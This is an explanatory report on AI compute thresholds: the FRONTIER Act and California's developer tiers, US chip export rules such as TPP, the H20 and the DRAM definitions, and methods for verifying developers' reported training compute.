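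The bill improves on California's law in one respect, because the Commerce Department could adjust the thresholds by rule as technology changes (Restrepo 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). An earlier federal bill, which also used 10^26, would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition but required Congress to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, then after a 12-month delay developers could reach the capability a threshold was meant to cover with a third of the compute. The power to change the threshold by rule may therefore matter more than the starting number. But the Commerce Department could also use that power to raise the threshold, and it never replaced the provisional figure in the 2023 order.

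A federal threshold could also override state thresholds. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft by the same two sponsors that would have suspended state AI laws for three years. A federal law with a similar clause and a threshold of 10^26 could prevent California from applying a lower one.

### Regulating companies by what they spend

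In 2025, Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, proposed regulating the companies that spend the most on AI research and development instead of trying to sort individual models. Epoch AI has suggested rules for whole organisations, which would also avoid arguments over which kinds of compute to count.

This approach deals with all three mechanisms above. When a company finds a better algorithm, its next model may take fewer operations to train, but the company usually spends the savings on more research. Its budget also covers the teacher, the student, the synthetic data and the reward models, so nobody has to divide the compute among them. The duties could apply to the company's internal use of models, including those it never releases. A company that spends billions on AI research should also be able to afford a safety team.

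The FRONTIER Act's duties increase with the size of the developer. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, defines the tiers by revenue and spending together, and BillTrack50 describes the spending as money spent on AI development.

| Company test | Yearly revenue | AI development spending |
|---|---|---|
| California: large frontier developer | over $500 million | no test |
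| FRONTIER Act: large | over $50 million | at least $1 billion |
| FRONTIER Act: very large | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion |

If a laboratory with $60 million in sales and $1.2 billion in research spending trained a model above 10^26, the federal bill would treat it as large, but California wouldn't. A profitable software company that trained such a model, with $600 million in sales and $300 million in AI spending, would be large only in California. The federal test is better at identifying the developers of the most advanced systems, but both tests miss a well-funded laboratory with no sales.

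The bill's tiers still depend on the compute threshold, so they share its weakness. A company that spent $5 billion a year on research but trained every model with 9 × 10^25 operations wouldn't be a frontier developer, regardless of its size. A company with one model above the threshold and ten below it would be covered, but the release reports that PolicyRisk describes apply only to frontier models, so they would leave out the other ten. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, which drops the model test, would cover both companies.

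Spending is also hard to measure. Accountants have standard rules for research costs in general but not for the part that concerns AI. It is unclear, for example, whether to count a carmaker's work on self-driving software, or the salary of an engineer who improves both the training code and the customer app. The same chips often train models at night and answer customers during the day, and only the company's own logs record how it divided the time. A company spending close to $1 billion could move a good deal of money out of "development" without breaking any accounting rule.

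Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and that including or excluding compute a partner controls can change an estimate by around 10 to 25 per cent. A laboratory with $900 million of its own spending would pass a $1 billion threshold if a partner's compute added 25 per cent. Cloud companies also invest in the AI laboratories that buy chip time from them, so they may charge those laboratories less than other customers.

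These problems are smaller than they look for the biggest developers, whose budgets far exceed any likely threshold. They matter more for companies with mid-sized budgets, where a spending test can fail in a way that a low compute threshold doesn't. The chip time for DeepSeek-V3 would have cost about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, and a small team that distils a strong open model can get much of its ability for even less. Regulating companies by spending is therefore a good way to find out what the richest laboratories are about to build, but it is poorly suited to stopping cheap copies of their earlier models.

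## US chip export controls: manufacturing labels replaced by physical measurements

The United States also sets thresholds for the chips used to train AI models. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and the requirement extends to many chips made abroad with American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has rewritten the technical limits several times, usually because companies could make or sell something useful just outside them. Companies have been adapting to these limits, and regulators responding, for longer than with any other AI compute threshold.

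### Process names such as "7 nanometre"

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length. Until the 1990s, that length was roughly the size of a real feature, such as the gate that switches a transistor on and off. Each generation shrank lengths to about 0.7 times their previous size, which halved the area of a transistor.

Manufacturers later found other ways to improve transistors, but they kept multiplying the number in the name by about 0.7 for each new generation. TSMC's 16-nanometre process had the same wire spacing as its 20-nanometre process but differently shaped transistors. In a typical 7-nanometre process, the centres of the closest wires are about 40 nanometres apart, and those of the gates are more than 50 nanometres apart.

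A company can also rename a process. In 2021 Intel gave the name "Intel 7" to an improved version of its 10-nanometre process, which packed transistors about as tightly as its rivals' 7-nanometre processes. The new name was arguably fairer, but under a rule for processes of "7 nanometres or less", the name change alone would have made Intel's factories subject to controls. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, calls its most advanced processes N+1 and N+2, names that don't include a length.

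The US rules still use a process name, but they add a physical test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) treats a logic chip (one that calculates rather than stores data) as advanced if it comes from a "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or if its transistors are non-planar. A planar transistor lies flat on the silicon. In a non-planar one, the channel that carries the current stands up like a fin or runs through the gate as a wire or sheet. The difference is visible under an electron microscope once the chip is cut open. Intel's 22-nanometre process of 2012 used fins, so the physical test covers it even though its name is above the limit.

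### The memory rule

Factories in China that make "advanced-node" chips face extra restrictions on the equipment they can buy. DRAM, the main working memory of computers, used to count as advanced-node if it was made with a process whose half-pitch was 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch is half the distance from one line in a repeating pattern to the next. Unlike the label "7 nanometre", it is meant to be a real dimension, but it measures how fine the pattern is, not how much data the chip holds.

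The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) replaced this test in December 2024. It describes two ways factories could improve the memory they make without meeting the old definition.

- They could use a more compact memory cell, the structure that stores one bit. A standard cell takes up the area of about six squares whose sides are one half-pitch long. At 18 nanometres that is 6 × 18², or 1,944 square nanometres. Manufacturers are developing cells that need only four squares, which at 20 nanometres would take 4 × 20², or 1,600. Such a chip would store more data in the same area and still be outside an 18-nanometre limit.
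- They could stack chips on top of one another. High-bandwidth memory, the kind that sits next to the processor in most AI accelerators, consists of such stacks. Eight layers of older memory hold eight times as much data over the same area, with no change in half-pitch.

The new definition covered DRAM with a cell area below 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. For a stack, the density is the total capacity of the layers divided by the area the stack occupies. A stack of eight layers that each hold 0.15 gigabits per square millimetre therefore has a density of 1.2 gigabits per square millimetre, about four times the limit.

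BIS had to correct both figures six weeks later. It had taken them from an industry roadmap's description of 18-nanometre memory, which is a theoretical model. (A cell of 0.0019 square micrometres is the 1,944 square nanometres worked out above.) Real 18-nanometre factories made larger cells, so the definition missed some of the plants it was meant to cover. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security changed the limits to match actual production:

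| Test for advanced DRAM | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cell area, in square micrometres | below 0.0019 | below 0.0026 |
| Density, in gigabits per square millimetre | above 0.288 | above 0.20 |
| Vertical connections through each chip | no test | more than 3,000 |

The January definition covered a factory making cells of 0.0022 square micrometres, which the December definition did not. The January rule also corrected a note with instructions to measure density in gigabytes, although the limit was in gigabits. A gigabyte is eight gigabits, so a company following the note would have needed eight times the density to reach the limit. The third test identifies memory designed for stacking by its vertical connections, which the layers need to exchange data.

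The new tests are better than the old one because they measure what the buyer gets. But replacing a label with a measurement requires data on real products, and for those six weeks the rule based on measurements was looser than the label-based rule it replaced.

### The 2022 limits and the A800 and H800

BIS used measured quantities for AI processors from the start. The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it worked on, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then widely used for training, scored 4,992 on the first and 600 on the second, so both thresholds were at or just below the specifications of an existing chip.

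The controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one. It kept the arithmetic speed and slowed the connections to 400 gigabytes per second. It could then legally sell the A800, a version of the A100, and the H800, a version of the faster H100, in China.

The connection limit had a technical basis, since slow links leave chips waiting for one another's results during training. But skilled engineers can partly compensate by reorganising the work so that less data has to travel. DeepSeek's engineers did this when they trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, for example by limiting how many machines each token's experts could be spread across. They reached normal utilisation despite the slower links.

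The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) similarly concluded that chips outside the 2022 limits could provide "nearly comparable" training capability, and it revised the limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). As the National Law Review explains, the October 2023 rule dropped connection speed as a test, kept the performance limit and added a limit on performance density.

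### Total processing performance

The new rule also gave the performance figure a full definition. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, "total processing performance", or TPP, replaced the earlier product of bits and trillions of operations per second. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second (in trillions) × bit length

The factor of 2 in the TPP formula counts each multiply-accumulate step as two operations, as data sheets do. An A100 does 156 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers, which is the 312 trillion operations on its data sheet, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Counting each step as one operation would give 2,496, about half the limit.

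Multiplying by bit length adjusts for number format, which made DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours hard to interpret. The A100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, at 624 trillion operations per second, but 624 × 8 is again 4,992. If a chip's formats give different results, the highest one counts. The definition also excludes the higher speeds that chips reach by skipping zeros, whereas the 2023 executive order did not specify whether to count them for clusters.

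Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, from the law firm Wiley, explains that the density limit was meant to stop companies from combining many smaller chips to match a restricted one. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. If it were divided into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the 4,800 threshold. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its performance density would still be about 19.

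Export Compliance Daily sets out the limits, which BIS repeated unchanged in January 2025:

| TPP | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | stricter |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | stricter |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | lighter |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | lighter |

A chip is now covered if it meets any one row, whereas in 2022 it had to meet both conditions. The A800 and H800 have the same TPP as the chips they were based on, so both fell into the stricter category.

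A designer can lower a chip's performance density by making the chip larger, but only silicon with non-planar transistors counts towards the area. Adding cheap silicon with older, planar transistors therefore doesn't help, and the designer has to leave expensive modern silicon idle. Chips with a TPP below 1,600 have no density limit, so a company can still export small chips and rely on the buyer to connect many of them.

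The new rule kept one label-based exemption, mainly as a concession to gaming. It applies to chips with a TPP under 4,800 that their makers didn't design or market for data centres. If two chips each have a TPP of 4,700 and an area of 700 square millimetres, for a density of 6.7, the one marketed for data centres is in the stricter category, while the one marketed to gamers isn't covered. Officials can look up how a chip is marketed, but the seller chooses the marketing, and a buyer can put a gaming chip in a data centre.

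### The H20 and the speed of memory

Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just over 1 per cent below the 2,400 threshold. The H20 has the same piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, with much of its arithmetic capacity disabled. Dividing its TPP by that area gives a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 at which a chip with this TPP would have been covered.

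| Chip | TPP | Density | Connections, GB per second | Memory speed, GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |

The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is faster. Its connections are back at full speed because the rule no longer limited them.

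Memory speed matters most when a model generates text. To produce one token, a chip must read every active parameter from memory but does only two operations with each. For a dense model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each (70 gigabytes), an H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds to read the parameters and less than half a millisecond to do the arithmetic. It can therefore generate up to 57 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 48 for an H100.

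The advantage disappears when many people use the model at once, because the chip can read each parameter once and apply it to all of their requests. In this example, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and about 300 on the H100. Training also processes many tokens together, so the H20 is a poor chip for pre-training. But reasoning models and reinforcement learning both require generating a lot of text, and both became much more important after October 2023. Arithmetic speed was a fairly good proxy for a chip's usefulness when pre-training took nearly all the compute, but it has become less accurate since.

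BIS restricted fast memory in December 2024, but only as a separate product. The limit is 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the memory's package. It doesn't apply to memory packaged with a chip whose main function is processing. A Chinese company could therefore import high-bandwidth memory attached to an H20, even though it couldn't freely import the same kind of memory by itself.

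In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The letter closed the gap faster than a new rule would have, but other chip designers couldn't find the limit in the published definition.

### Who supplies the figure

The rule bases TPP on the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure, not on a laboratory measurement. This works well for a company like Nvidia. Customers pay for speed, so Nvidia has a reason not to understate the figure, and they run their own tests, so it would be caught if it overstated the figure much.

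A little-known company that orders chips from a contract manufacturer may have no public brochure, and if the chips are bound for a restricted buyer, it has an incentive to understate their speed. The manufacturer can't easily check, because contracts may forbid it to analyse the design file and the file doesn't show performance clearly. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security reported persistent evasion through intermediaries and shell companies.

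The rule uses cruder quantities that the manufacturer can determine itself. If a chip comes from an advanced process, the manufacturer must presume that it is a controlled data-centre chip. A specification from a government-vetted designer can overcome this presumption. So can evidence that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, if the manufacturer or a vetted packaging company packaged the chip outside the restricted countries.

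The manufacturer estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the chip's area by the greatest density its process can achieve. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a chip of 250 square millimetres has at most 25 billion, which is under the limit. The estimate may be far too high because no real design fills every space, so a chip whose estimate is under the limit can safely be cleared. Only designs close to the limit need a detailed count from the design file.

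Under an earlier guideline, manufacturers were supposed to be suspicious of a product if it had more than 50 billion transistors and contained high-bandwidth memory. BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could reach the performance limit. A customer could also order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package several together, so the new count covers the whole package.

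For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the rule raises the transistor limit to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. It doesn't mention 2028, so read literally, the limit would fall back to 30 billion that year. Setting the limits in advance saves the regulator from revisiting them every year, but the regulator has to guess how fast transistor counts in ordinary chips will grow.

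### The rules at the end of 2026

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed which chips are likely to be approved for export to China, but not how it calculates TPP. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider exports case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of such chips. Applications for faster chips still face a presumption of denial. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so its TPP is over three times the 4,800 limit and nearly seven times the H20's. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the new limit.

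The published limits now include memory speed. Any link between the processor and memory counts as either memory speed or connection speed, so a designer can't avoid both categories by describing the link differently. But the memory speed limit is so high that the H20, at 4,000, is well below it. Measuring memory speed did not make the policy stricter, because the level of the limit was a separate decision.

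The exporter also has to show that the total TPP of the product shipped to China is no more than half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. It can no longer rely on published specifications alone, and the testing requirement is the most demanding check in any of the compute rules discussed here. An independent American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test each shipment before it leaves the country. The laboratory chooses a representative sample and confirms the TPP, memory speed, connection speed and memory capacity.

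In November 2026 BIS added a threshold for whole data centres. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), calls the products "super intelligence (SI) chips", following the White House's new vocabulary, but the threshold is in TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters anywhere in the world need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The rule took effect on 19 November and is open for comment until 19 January 2027.

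The threshold of 12 million TPP (total processing performance) is equivalent to about 758 H200s. The cluster DeepSeek used to train V3 had 2.7 times as much computing power. A customer with exactly the threshold amount would need almost 13 months to perform 10^25 operations at 40 per cent utilisation. The threshold is also less than a hundredth of the computing speed above which the 2023 executive order required companies to report a cluster.

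Like that order's cluster test, the new threshold limits computing speed but not how long the chips are used. A Chinese company that rents 700 H200s for two years stays below the threshold and could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. One that rents 5,000 for a month is far above it but could perform only about 5 × 10^24. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several sites, because the rule adds up the capacity of data centres networked to work as a unit.

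According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule also does the following:

- requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying buyers with American headquarters
- leaves manufacturers fewer ways to clear chips from designers the government hasn't vetted
- formally repeals most of the 2025 export framework, including its unenforced licence requirement for model weights

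### An earlier metric: MTOPS

American regulators had gone through a similar cycle with whole computers. From the early 1990s they rated them in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a figure calculated from the processor's design. In 1996, selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a military user in a country such as China or Russia required a licence. Ordinary business computers soon approached each new limit, and by 2002 repeated increases had brought the general threshold for these countries to 190,000 MTOPS. Buyers could also connect many uncontrolled computers to make a powerful one.

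In 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits and gives vector processors, the kind found in specialised supercomputers, three times as much weight as ordinary ones. This suited a concern with weapons simulations, which need high precision. The metric is of little use for AI, which relies on lower-precision arithmetic. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers but at most 19.5 trillion on 64-bit ones, and an H20 performs only about 1 trillion on 64-bit numbers. The metric became obsolete without anyone gaming it, because the use that worried governments changed.

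### What carries over to models

Some of the techniques in the chip rules would work for training compute. A law could define an operation as precisely as the TPP formula does, including the number format. It could also start with a deliberately high estimate, as the chip rules do for transistors. If a developer's chips could not have reached 10^25 operations even by running at full speed for the whole project, there would be no need to argue about utilisation or synthetic data. Only developers whose chips could have reached that threshold would have to produce a detailed count.

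With the H20, Nvidia reduced the quantity that the rule measured and kept or improved the others. Laws that limit training compute have a similar weakness, because a developer can improve its model without exceeding the limit by using distillation or letting the model reason for longer. Developers may do this even if they aren't trying to avoid the law, because these methods save money.

Raising the limit is easier to justify for chips than for models, because a dangerous model remains dangerous even after better models exist. Export controls are largely meant to keep China's computing capacity behind that of the United States, so officials can allow an older chip once American companies have much better ones.

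A chip's performance is easier to check than the compute used in a training run. Thousands of H200s share the same design, so a laboratory can test a few and learn about the rest. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test, and the chip will be about as fast next year. A training run happens once and leaves no count of its operations in the weights, and repeating it to check the total would take as much compute as the original. The developer may also train the model further, which makes an accurate total out of date. An inspector therefore has to rely on records made during training, whether kept by the developer or cloud provider or logged by the chips.

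## Checking a reported compute figure: audits, logs and hardware records

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the April 2026 review, found that regulators in the EU, the US and the UK still mostly accept developers' own compute totals. They also have no independent technical way to check that a company has disclosed all its large training runs, or that nobody has got around a threshold.

A compute total can therefore be measured without being verified. The two counts for DeepSeek-V3 agree fairly closely, which makes an honest mistake unlikely, but both rely entirely on DeepSeek's own numbers. Companies can understate their totals, by accident or on purpose, and figures from a single source can be consistent but wrong.

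The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that outsiders can feasibly measure and check compute, for example by looking at how fast the chips calculate, what memory they have and how they are linked. These hardware properties limit what a developer could have done with its chips, but don't show what it did.

### What each kind of record can confirm

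| Record | What a checker can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | the most a site could compute in a given time | how long the chips worked, and on what |
| Electricity readings | roughly how hard the whole site worked | whether it was training, and which model |
| Cloud bills | the chip-hours a customer paid for | work on the customer's own chips or with other providers |
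| Job logs | which job used which chips, when and for which model | whether the log is complete and its labels are right |
| Published parameters and tokens | the total from the short formula | whether the token count is true |

Cloud bills are the easiest place to start, because providers already record chip types, chip-hours, network layout and power use for their own business. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this source as usable today. It also cites a proposal for providers to total each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. For a threshold of 10^25 operations, which takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, a warning set at half would come at about 3.5 million hours. Each provider's total would be incomplete for customers who use several providers, unless the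 providers pooled their figures.

Software can also classify a job by its pattern of power and network use. According to the review, such classifiers identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who try to disguise their work. Even with honest customers, a classifier this accurate can produce more false alarms than correct flags if training runs are rare. If 20 of 1,000 jobs are training runs and the classifier is wrong 5 per cent of the time on every kind of job, it would correctly flag 19 training runs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs.

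The legal definition of training compute also affects which records a checker needs. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that unclear accounting rules can create loopholes, and calls for rules that don't discourage companies from reducing risks. The European Commission leaves safety tests out of its count, so a company can run more of them without moving closer to the threshold. But electricity readings and cloud bills include these tests, so a checker needs a log of each job's purpose to subtract them.

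### From electricity to a ceiling on operations

A large data centre needs a grid connection and a meter, so an outsider may be able to learn its power use without the developer's help. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100 chips, or one kilowatt per chip. If a site of that size ran for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at full 16-bit speed, it would perform

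10,000 × (989 × 10^12) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 7.7 × 10^25 operations

One kilowatt per chip is only a rough average. An H100 can draw about 700 watts by itself, and the rest goes to the server, the network and the cooling, so a more efficient site could fit more chips into the same 10 megawatts. The compute estimate also depends on the number format and the utilisation.

| Assumptions for 10 megawatts over 90 days | Operations |
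|---|---|
| 0.7 kilowatts per chip, full 8-bit speed | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 0.7 kilowatts per chip, full 16-bit speed | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 1 kilowatt per chip, full 16-bit speed | 7.7 × 10^25 |
| 1 kilowatt per chip, 40 per cent utilisation | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 20 per cent utilisation | 1.1 × 10^25 |

The highest figure is 20 times the lowest, far outside the 30 per cent margin the European Commission allows. Only the figure in the top row is a safe upper limit for H100s, and newer chips that do more work per unit of energy would raise that limit.

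A checker can use such a ceiling to rule out a large training run, but not to prove that one took place. On the top row's assumptions, a site that drew less than about 4.5 megawatts over the 90 days could not have performed 10^26 operations, and one that drew less than 450 kilowatts could not have performed 10^25. Most serious AI developers use far more power than that, so the method mainly helps clear small companies.

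Power use also doesn't show whether computers are running AI training, climate simulation or financial modelling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often attempts to detect training from power use give false alarms. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts.

### Measuring the chips directly

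Readings from individual chips are much more informative than a meter for the whole building. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable, to measure the current flowing into an AI chip during 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to the permitted work alone (idling and inference), so that it would flag anything that looked different.

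The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When run as a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes in which training was mixed with permitted inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a real system would have to combine readings from many chips before alerting inspectors.

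The method depends on a clean recording of permitted work. An inspector would have to supervise the recording, because if it is corrupt, the monitor can miss training without any sign of a problem. Leaving idling out of the recording is an obvious mistake, because the monitor then raises an alarm almost constantly when the chip is idle. The method distinguishes training from inference but doesn't count operations or identify the model, so it suits a ban on training better than a threshold.

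Counting operations inside the chip would be more direct. H100s already have counters for this, but they are meant for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware (the chip's built-in software) can reach them. One proposal would add 10,000 small security blocks to each chip, taking up less than 1 per cent of an H100's area. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that purpose-built systems would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers started in January 2027, regulators could begin relying on these systems sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

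### Logging every chip-hour

Company records could be ready much sooner. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a four-step system in which AI companies account for all their computing and an auditor checks the account. They want to slow AI development by shifting compute from "capabilities" research, which makes AI more capable, to safety work and serving customers. Each company would need proof that the others were doing this.

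The company logs all use of its chips in a database, measured in chip-hours. Each entry records who ran the job, when, and on what type of chip. Entries for research jobs also list the code and datasets used, any other jobs started by that job, and the AI agent that started it, if there was one. Entries for inference include the model, the number of tokens and whether the output is later used in training.

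That last item would help with the European count, because a regulator with access to the database could add the compute used to generate private training data to the compute used to train the model.

The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100 hours. The right conversion depends on the work. An H20 hour is worth about 0.15 H100 hours by arithmetic speed, but about 1.2 by memory speed. A single ratio will therefore be wrong for either training or inference. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the ratios they use.

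People and AI systems then sort the jobs. Any work that makes AI more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't give a precise definition and that there are many edge cases. Finally, the company estimates how much of its compute was idle.

The company publishes the share of its compute that goes to each use, perhaps every two weeks. In one example, 64 per cent goes to capabilities research, 19 per cent to serving customers, 4 per cent each to safeguards and other research, and 7 per cent is idle. The remaining 2 per cent serves customers but also produces material for training. The company also reports the method, the likely error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

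The company picks about 30 projects from outside capabilities research at random, with probability proportional to their compute, and describes them in the report. This small sample can be quite effective at exposing misclassified compute, provided a reader can recognise a misclassified project from its description. If 10 per cent of the compute reported as outside capabilities research belongs under it, the chance that at least one of the 30 projects is misclassified is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 per cent. If the share is 2 per cent, the chance is only 45 per cent for one report but about 91 per cent over four.

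In an audit, an outside auditor verifies the company's disclosure. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says the auditor must confirm both that the compute they can see was used as the company claims and that the company has no other compute. Good logs help a great deal with the first task but not with the second, which requires evidence from outside the log, such as purchase records, cloud contracts and electricity readings.

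### How much a 6 per cent error would matter

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic scheme is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They estimate that with additional auditing measures, the error would be about 6 per cent even under that pressure. This untested estimate depends on the auditor finding all of the company's compute and on the company classifying its research correctly. A real penalty for misreporting would also help. They suggest putting the disclosures in a company's SB 53 safety framework at first and later in its financial reports, where false statements are riskier for executives. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

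An error of 6 per cent would matter under a cap that limits capabilities research to 15 per cent of a company's compute. If the error is 6 per cent of total compute, a company that reported 15 per cent might be using 21 per cent, which is two-fifths more than the cap allows.

The error could be larger than a threshold on individual models, so an auditor could get a company's overall shares nearly right and still miss a whole model. Suppose a company has chips equivalent to 500,000 H100s. Six per cent of that is equivalent to 30,000 H100s, which could perform about 9 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, or nine times the European threshold.

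The published shares also don't give the number of operations used for any one model. To enforce a threshold, a regulator would need the underlying database and a way to convert chip-hours into operations. The proposal is still probably the most useful one for existing laws, because it needs no new hardware and the database would contain nearly everything on the European Commission's list of work to count or leave out.

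### International agreements

Governments that don't trust each other need stronger checks than a domestic regulator does. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements on advanced AI. Those that set a threshold for training compute set it between 10^22 and 10^27 operations. The highest threshold is 100,000 times the lowest and would require a very different kind of inspection.

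| Threshold | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days, at 40 per cent utilisation | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 4 | 4 kilowatts |
| 10^25 | 3,300 | 3.3 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 33,000 | 33 megawatts |
| 10^27 | 330,000 | 330 megawatts |

Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, largely because of their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. They would help to enforce a compute threshold of 10^26 or 10^27 operations, but they cannot detect four chips in an office cupboard.

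Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden chips. They expect the first two to remain possible as the threshold falls, but not the third. Inspectors at a monitored site can check every chip and shut off the power if necessary, and only a handful of companies make advanced chips.

Some chips are already hard to locate. Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. If those chips are as fast as H100s, 1 per cent of them could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 90 days.

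The proposals are by Aguirre, Baker and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, Wasil and colleagues, Scher and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison shows which checks each one includes:

| Proposal | Inspectors on site | Checks on declared training runs | Tracking of chips | Physical search for hidden sites |
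|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | no | cryptographic proof | yes | no |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | yes | none | yes | no |
| Baker and colleagues | yes | proof and repeat runs | yes | yes |
| Harack and colleagues | yes | cryptographic proof | yes | yes |
| Miotti and colleagues | yes | none | yes | yes |
| Scher and colleagues | yes | repeat runs | yes | yes |
| Scher and Thiergart | yes | proof and repeat runs | yes | yes |
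| Wasil and colleagues | yes | none | yes | yes |

A cryptographic proof would let a developer show mathematically that it trained a model as declared. In a repeat run, a checker redoes some of the declared work and compares the results. Both test the declaration much more directly than a camera in the data centre does, but three of the eight proposals include neither. Those three would rely on inspectors, chip tracking or advance approval, so it might be difficult to show that a run declared at 9 × 10^25 operations didn't actually use 1.2 × 10^26.

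Better algorithms also make enforcement harder. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. This would keep the threshold in line with capability, but it would also make violations harder to detect. If efficiency improved 2.5-fold each year, after three years a developer could reach the lowered threshold in 90 days using about 2 megawatts instead of 33. A power draw of 2 megawatts is well below what satellites reliably detect.

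### Trade secrets, privacy and intrusion

Better verification generally means showing more to outsiders. A competitor who saw a complete log of research jobs, with their code and datasets, would learn what a company was working on and which ideas it had dropped. Dean and Larsen limit the damage by showing the database to an auditor and only the shares and sample projects to the public. The auditor would still become an attractive target for spies, and any of its staff who later joined a rival would know a lot about the company's research.

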